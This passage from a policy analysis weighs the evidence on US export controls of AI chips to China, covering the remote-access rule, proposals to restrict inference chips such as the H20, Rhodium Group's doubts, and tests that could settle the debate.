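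Companies also applied to ship 3.4 million H200s and comparable chips in about six months, which suggests that buyers had few good alternatives. When the remote-access rule came out, Tencent's president said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

The weakness of this position is that supporters can always say the controls need more time. In early 2025 Rhodium reported that American officials expected the effect to become clearer as Nvidia's Blackwell chips spread through data centers outside China. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were still only months behind. Supporters can fairly answer that Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips abroad, and that V4-Flash carries traces of Blackwell hardware. But then they are claiming that controls would work if the government enforced them, which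 is harder to prove and depends on whether the government can enforce them. CSIS claims less than most supporters, saying that controls can at best slow China's efforts.

### The case for restricting chips that run models

Somala accepts that export controls take time to work and concludes that they should cover the H20 immediately. Old chips stay useful for generating text, so each year of sales adds to China's usable stock. He also expects demand for generation to grow as reasoning models write training data for later models and AI agents run experiments. China's scattered data centers are also better suited to generation than to pre-training.

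The worked example above supports Somala's main point, but one of his calculations doesn't hold up. He says R1 is about 27 times cheaper to run than o1, and argues that a 30-fold efficiency advantage would let China generate nearly twice as much as America even with a fifteenth of the hardware. But the 27-fold figure is close to the ratio of the two companies' prices, which include profit. RAND thought it was unclear whether DeepSeek had any real cost advantage. DeepSeek also published its designs, so American companies can use them on their larger stock of chips.

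A better objection is that Chinese chips compete best at running models, so blocking the H20 would give Huawei the part of the market where its products are closest to good enough. Analysts cited in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, say that demand for affordable AI services could speed up the move to Chinese chips, although tighter controls could partly limit access to advanced computing power. Somala's policy therefore depends on Huawei being unable to make enough chips for several more years. Production estimates suggest that this is likely through 2027 and uncertain after that.

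### Rhodium's doubts about the whole strategy

Rhodium Group doesn't think R1 made large clusters unnecessary, but it argues in *Silent Saboteurs* that American policy needs too many things to go right at once. Washington has to restrict Chinese chip production, confine Chinese AI to its home market, make the rest of the world depend on American technology, and stop rivals from copying expensive American models. It also has to be right that energy demand will keep rising with AI demand.

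R1 most weakens the hope that chip controls would keep Chinese AI from spreading abroad. China can't export many chips, but it can still export a model because anyone can download the weights. Users still need chips to run R1, though, and outside China those are mostly American, so the United States could keep the market for hardware even if it lost the market for models.

In its December 2026 analysis, Rhodium argues that both camps overlook the drawbacks of what they recommend. It also finds that either policy requires the government to stop smuggling and unregulated remote access first. Even Huang's approach requires this, because selling chips gives Washington no power over a buyer who can get better ones from a smuggler.

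### What would settle the disagreement

The remote-access rule offers the best test of chip controls so far. If controls work with a delay of one to two years, the lag of Chinese models on private tests should grow between late 2027 and the end of 2028. If efficiency makes up for lost chips, the lag should stay about the same. A ban on copying or an American pause would also change the national average, so comparing companies would be more informative. If the rule works, Chinese developers that depended on rented chips in Southeast Asia should fall behind those that had their own.

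A shortage of chips for running models should affect users sooner, as companies raise prices, limit free use or make their models reason more briefly. If Chinese companies keep cutting prices and lengthening answers after losing access to chips abroad, then either Huawei's chips are making up the shortfall or companies are getting around the rule.

It is harder to test whether Nvidia's sales to China would slow Huawei down. Huawei should grow more slowly when Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia if Huang is right, and about as fast either way if Amodei is. Allowing H200 sales to China might have settled the question, but Beijing kept most of the chips out.

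These tests would not settle all of the disagreement, because some of it is about how much a few months matter. Rhodium traces much of the argument to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. An extra three months could justify strict controls if that process gives the leader a decisive advantage. If its effects arrive gradually, three months would matter very little, and the lost sales and China's faster move to its own chips would count for more.
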